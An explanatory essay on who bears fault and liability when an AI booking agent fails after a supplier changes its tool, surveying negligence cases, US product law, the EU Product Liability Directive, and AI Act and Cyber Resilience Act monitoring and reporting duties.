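An incident review can identify the error that caused a loss without settling who was to blame or who should pay. Suppose the courier company announces a month ahead that it will rename a field, the shop's owner ignores the notice, and the agent's failed bookings make a customer's present arrive late. The courier company's engineers helped cause the delay by renaming the field, but they did nothing wrong. The owner is to blame for ignoring the notice. Whether the owner has to pay depends on what the shop promised. If it guaranteed next-day delivery, it owes a refund, and it would owe one even if the owner had read every notice.

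Calling a mistake the agent's updating error describes what went wrong but does not assign fault, because an AI agent cannot owe money for a loss it causes. To assign fault, we have to ask which person or company could have prevented the error at a reasonable cost.

### Who could have prevented it

For the courier agent, the model developer is the AI company that trained the language model. The harness builder is the software firm that turned the model into a booking agent, the operator is the shop, and the user is the employee who tells the agent which parcels to send.

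| Error | Party best placed to prevent it | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The agent expects tools never to change | Model developer | Train it on tools that change |
| The agent doesn't know about an announced change | Operator | Pass on the notice |
| The agent never sees the full error message | Harness builder | Stop cutting messages off |
| The agent sees the message and ignores it | Model developer | Train it to read replies, and test that it does |
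| The agent repeats the same mistake every day | Harness builder and operator | Give it a memory, or report the fault and install the fix |
| The agent sends a parcel to an address that was wrong from the start | User | Check the address |

Several parties can often prevent the same error. A rule that stops the agent after three failed calls would limit the damage from every error in the table except the wrong address, and the harness builder could add it in an afternoon. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should usually fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. By that standard, the harness builder bears a good deal of responsibility even for errors that begin in the model.

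Responsibility can also go unassigned within a single company. If three employees each see one odd failure and nobody's job is to look for a pattern, the company makes an updating error although none of the three did. The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models is meant to prevent this for the most serious risks. According to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department, developers must decide who oversees these risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance that the management works.

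### Negligence and unprecedented events

Many claims over accidents rest on negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. A defendant can be negligent even if nothing like the accident had ever happened before, because they need only have been able to foresee the general kind of harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963, Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion that nobody could have expected burned him badly. The House of Lords still held the Post Office liable, because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could reach them.

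The outcome depends on how broadly the court describes the event. A defendant will prefer a narrow description, such as "one field was renamed on one night", and a claimant will prefer a broad one, such as "a supplier changed its software". It helps to ask which precaution would have prevented the loss and what else it would have prevented. For example, fetching the tool description each morning guards against any renamed field, which supports the broad description.

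Reasonable care also depends on the burden of the precaution. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is careless if

burden of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

Suppose the tool changes one night in a hundred and each change leads to £200 of losses. The expected loss is £2 a morning. Fetching the tool description uses a penny's worth of computing, so skipping it is careless. Paying someone £5 a day to telephone the courier company would cost more than the expected loss. The loss that only the telephone call would have prevented is unavoidable prior error, and the rest is avoidable. Courts seldom have such clear figures and don't decide cases by arithmetic, but they also weigh the risk of a loss against the burden of preventing it.

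Negligence is usually easier to prove for updating error than for prior error. Once a failure has occurred, similar ones are foreseeable, and the dispute is then about how soon a reasonable company would have noticed and acted.

### Product law in the United States

American law also allows claims against those who make and sell products. Many state courts draw on the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law. It treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm and the product is not reasonably safe without that alternative. Either kind of error can reveal such a defect. If the agent sent ten identical bookings, the alternative might be the same agent with a stopping rule. The test counts only foreseeable risks, so the developer is usually not liable for unavoidable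 prior error.

The *Restatement* also requires a seller to warn of a risk after sale if a reasonable seller would have done so. This depends on four conditions: the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, it can identify the people at risk and assume they are unaware of it, it can reach them with a warning they can act on, and the risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them. A firm that sold lathes through dealers thirty years ago may be unable to find the owners. A firm that sells an agent by subscription has every customer's email address and can put a notice on the screen within minutes, so it can rarely argue that a warning was impractical. In effect, this is a rule against updating error by the seller. But the duty generally stops at warnings. A seller has to recall a product only if a law or regulator requires it, although a seller that starts a voluntary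 recall must carry it out with reasonable care.

State laws differ on these points, and US courts have disagreed about whether software on its own is a product. Courts also tend to leave purely financial losses to contract law, so the shop with the late parcels would probably have to rely on its contract with the firm that sold it the agent.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) imposes strict liability for defective products, including software (Article 4), so an injured person does not have to show that anyone was careless. The person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage (Article 10). A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires (Article 7).

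The directive covers products that companies first supply or put into use in the EU from 9 December 2026, while earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. The original text mistakenly applied the new rules to products launched after 9 December and the old ones to products launched before it, so neither would have covered a product launched that day. A correction in May 2026 changed "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

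Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. Property and data used only for professional purposes are not covered. If the courier agent sends a patient's medicine to the wrong depot and the patient falls ill, the patient may have a claim, but the shop cannot claim for its lost sales. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about a firm that sells an agent under its own brand, citing JPMorgan, which leaves losses from its AI agent with the client. Article 15 forbids contracts that limit liability to an injured person, but it does not help someone who has only lost money.

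**Products that keep learning.** Under Article 7, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. An agent that was safe at launch can therefore become defective through what it learns, for example if it saves a note to send every parcel by taxi. The court must also consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, a description that closely fits the courier's booking tool.

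An AI system can learn so much that the law treats it as a new product. According to DataGuidance's summary of the directive, if continuous learning substantially modifies a system, the modified system counts as entering the market when the change happens. By default, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or worsens an old one. Article 17 then starts a new ten-year period for claims. A developer that considers in advance what its agent might learn is less likely to face a new claims period.

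Article 8 can also transfer responsibility to a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into use. That company takes on the liability of a manufacturer. An operator that retrains an agent to do a riskier job could become liable in this way.

**Defects that nobody could discover.** Article 11 excuses a manufacturer that proves the defect was undiscoverable given "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge". Lawyers call this the development-risk defence. It resembles the excuse for unavoidable prior error but is much narrower. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1997, on similar words in the old directive, that the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, which can include papers a competent developer may not have read. The defect also has to be undiscoverable, not just unexpected.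 The courier company's change may have been unexpected, but the defect lies in how the agent responds to a renamed field, and a developer could discover that in an afternoon by renaming one.

The defence also depends on what could be known after deployment. It refers to knowledge when the product entered the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". Article 4 says that a manufacturer has control if, among other things, it can supply updates. An agent that runs on its maker's servers always stays within that control. The natural reading is that the maker loses the defence once anyone could have discovered the defect, even years after launch, though no court has yet interpreted the new wording.

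**Missing updates.** Article 11 also excuses a manufacturer if the defect probably did not exist when the product entered the market. This protects a kettle manufacturer if a later owner damages the wiring. Applied to software, the defence would excuse too much, because an unchanged agent can become unsafe when the world around it changes. The European Parliament and Council therefore removed the defence where the defect is within the manufacturer's control and comes from software, or from "a lack of software updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety". A company that releases a model for others to download and run may be unable to update their copies, so it could still rely on the defence.

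The removal does not affect the development-risk defence, so the manufacturer is not liable for failing to fix a defect that was undiscoverable throughout.

| Error | How the directive treats it |
|---|---|
| Avoidable prior error | Evidence of a defect, so the manufacturer is liable |
| Unavoidable prior error | Usually still a defect; the manufacturer escapes only by proving that nobody could have discovered it |
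| Updating error by the agent | Evidence of a defect, since tests could have revealed it |
| Harmful learning after sale | Can make the product defective; "it was safe when sold" is no defence while the manufacturer has control |
| Updating error by the manufacturer, which fails to supply a patch | Same |

Liability tracks the manufacturer's own updating error least closely. Suppose a researcher publishes a dangerous flaw on Monday, someone is injured on Wednesday, and the developer releases a patch on Thursday. The developer could hardly have acted faster, so it made no updating error. It is still likely to be liable, because by Wednesday the defect was discoverable and the developer had not yet released an update. A developer that ignored the flaw for a year would owe the injured person the same compensation.

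The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, and it often is, because behaviour alone seldom reveals which error an agent made. Under Article 9, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once a claim is plausible. Under Article 10, the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It also presumes a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, and it must prove any defence under Article 11 itself. A manufacturer that kept no record of what the agent saw and remembered will find it hard to rebut a presumption or prove a defence.

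When several companies are liable, Article 12 lets the injured person recover the full amount from any of them. The companies can then argue among themselves about whose error it was, using something like the table of parties above.

**National laws.** A directive takes effect through national legislation, and many countries are late. A survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that in late summer 2026 three member states had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had draft laws, seven were at an early stage and five had made no visible progress. The German parliament passed its law in early October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). If a country misses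 the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

Countries may also exclude the development-risk defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering. A developer could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany for the same unavoidable prior error.

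Claimants have to use contracts or national negligence law for financial losses and harm to businesses. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, then withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one system. By October 2026, lawmakers were divided over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

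### Duties to watch and to report

Liability rules apply after someone has suffered harm, but the EU's AI Act also requires companies to watch for problems. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) gives early detection of risks, accountability, quick action and public trust as the reasons. The reporting deadlines range from two to 15 days depending on severity, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025).

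The duties to report incidents and to monitor for them depend on each other. Without the duty to monitor, a company would have a reason not to look for incidents, because the reporting deadline starts when it learns of one.

It is unclear when these duties begin. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices. But Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore lists them as in force since 2 August 2026 for one group of Annex I products. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial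 intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, instead gives the later dates for incident reporting.

The later dates look right in practice. The postponed articles include the one that determines which systems are high-risk, so for now no system legally falls under the duties. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the later dates unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is not due until September 2027.

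Many agents will never be subject to these articles. For example, booking parcels is not a high-risk use, and the Act leaves cars to vehicle-safety law. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

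Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital elements, which include a wide range of software, to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes three steps: an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, an initial assessment within 72 hours and a final report later. An agent repeating a failed booking would not be a security incident, so its maker would not have to report it under the Act.

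### Should anyone excuse an unavoidable error?

One argument for excusing unavoidable prior error is fairness. A developer that did everything a competent developer could have done has nothing to correct, so punishing it would only punish bad luck. Punishment also discourages people from reporting what went wrong. US aviation therefore offers limited protection to pilots who report. Under a confidential reporting system that NASA has run since 1976, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. Incident reviews of AI agents depend on logs and candid explanations that only the companies have, so the argument for protecting those who report is at least as strong for AI.

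But the injured person also did nothing wrong and is less able to bear the loss. The company profits from the agent and can spread the cost of accidents over its customers or insure against it. Strict liability also affects whether companies deploy an agent at all, as the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980. Suppose an agent earns its operator £30 a day but causes £50 of harm a day to strangers, however carefully it is built. If the operator has to pay only for harm caused by carelessness, it pays nothing and keeps running the agent, and society loses £20 a day. If it has to pay for all the harm, it switches the agent off.

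Companies also have an incentive to call every failure unprecedented if doing so lets them escape payment. Any event is unprecedented when described in enough detail, so a company will spend money on showing how unusual the accident was. Stanciuc quotes a Green member of the European Parliament: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The company also gains by knowing little about the conditions its agent will meet.

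These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because fairness and candour mostly concern blame, while the case for strict liability concerns payment. A regulator can decline to fine a company that promptly reports an unavoidable error, and the company can still compensate the person it hurt. Strict liability may even encourage candour a little, because if a company has to pay whether or not it was careless, an internal email showing what it knew adds less to what it owes. The email could still lead to fines, and in the US to punitive damages, so the protection from penalties would have to be explicit.

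### Fixing the criteria in advance

One reply to the worry about excuses is that the developer should state before deployment what will count as novel. This prevents anyone from redescribing an accident afterwards and makes the accident less likely to look predictable in hindsight.

It matters who writes the criteria, because a developer that benefits when a condition counts as novel will define novelty broadly. If the courier agent's documents class "any change to a supplier's interface" as novel, all of the morning's failed bookings are excused in advance. If they instead exclude any type of change that has affected a comparable tool in the past five years, very few are. Both criteria are clear and predate the accident, so setting criteria early does not by itself make them fair. An outside reviewer could test a proposed criterion on last year's failures and judge it too loose if it classed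 40 of 50 as novel.

It would also be useful to require the agent to stop and ask for help whenever conditions meet the definition of novel. A developer that defined novelty more broadly would then have an excuse for more errors, but its agent would interrupt users more often and be less useful. The agent won't know to stop when a new situation looks the same as an old one, so in those cases people will still have to argue afterward about whether the change was foreseeable.

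Any list also goes out of date. The first failure of a new kind may deserve the excuse, but the second deserves it less, so someone has to add each new kind to the list by a set date. In the EU, the criteria could influence fines or contracts between companies, but Article 15 would prevent them from limiting what an injured person can recover.

### Deploying an agent that cannot learn

Suppose everyone involved knows that the courier company changes its tool several times a year, but the shop still uses an agent with frozen weights and no memory. After a change, the agent repeats its first mistake every morning. It may be doing as well as it can with what it has. Any fault lies in the decision to use such an agent there.

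A shipping case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), is a close parallel. In 1928 two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. Weather broadcasts had warned of the storm, but the tugs had no working radios, and few tug owners supplied them. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The crews made reasonable decisions given what they knew, but the owners had sent them to sea without a way to learn more.

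This does not mean that every agent should adapt. Adaptation can make an agent worse, and a frozen agent is easier to test because it will keep behaving much as it did in the test. Suppose the tool changes four times a year, and each change costs a shop with a frozen agent £200 a day until someone fixes the agent. If nobody checks, ten days pass before a customer complains. A daily check costs £2 a day and finds the problem after one day. An agent that adapts costs the shop only £50 per change, but once a year it learns something false that costs £3,000.

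| Arrangement | Loss from real changes | Loss from false lessons | Checks | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, nobody checks | £8,000 | £0 | £0 | £8,000 |
| Frozen, with a daily check | £800 | £0 | £730 | £1,530 |
| Adapts, nobody checks | £200 | £3,000 | £0 | £3,200 |

With these figures, the frozen agent is the best choice if someone monitors it and the worst if nobody does. Deploying an agent that cannot learn is careless if nobody is assigned to learn from its errors and update it.

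Who made that decision depends on what each party knew. If the seller advertised an agent that "gets to know your suppliers" and supplied a frozen one, the fault is largely the seller's. If the seller told the shop plainly that the agent would not learn and needed a daily check, and the shop left it unattended for a year, the shop is mainly at fault. A patient whose medicine went astray might not have to establish which of them was at fault. If the agent was defective, Article 13 of the directive prevents the manufacturer from reducing what it owes the patient by pointing to the shop's negligence.
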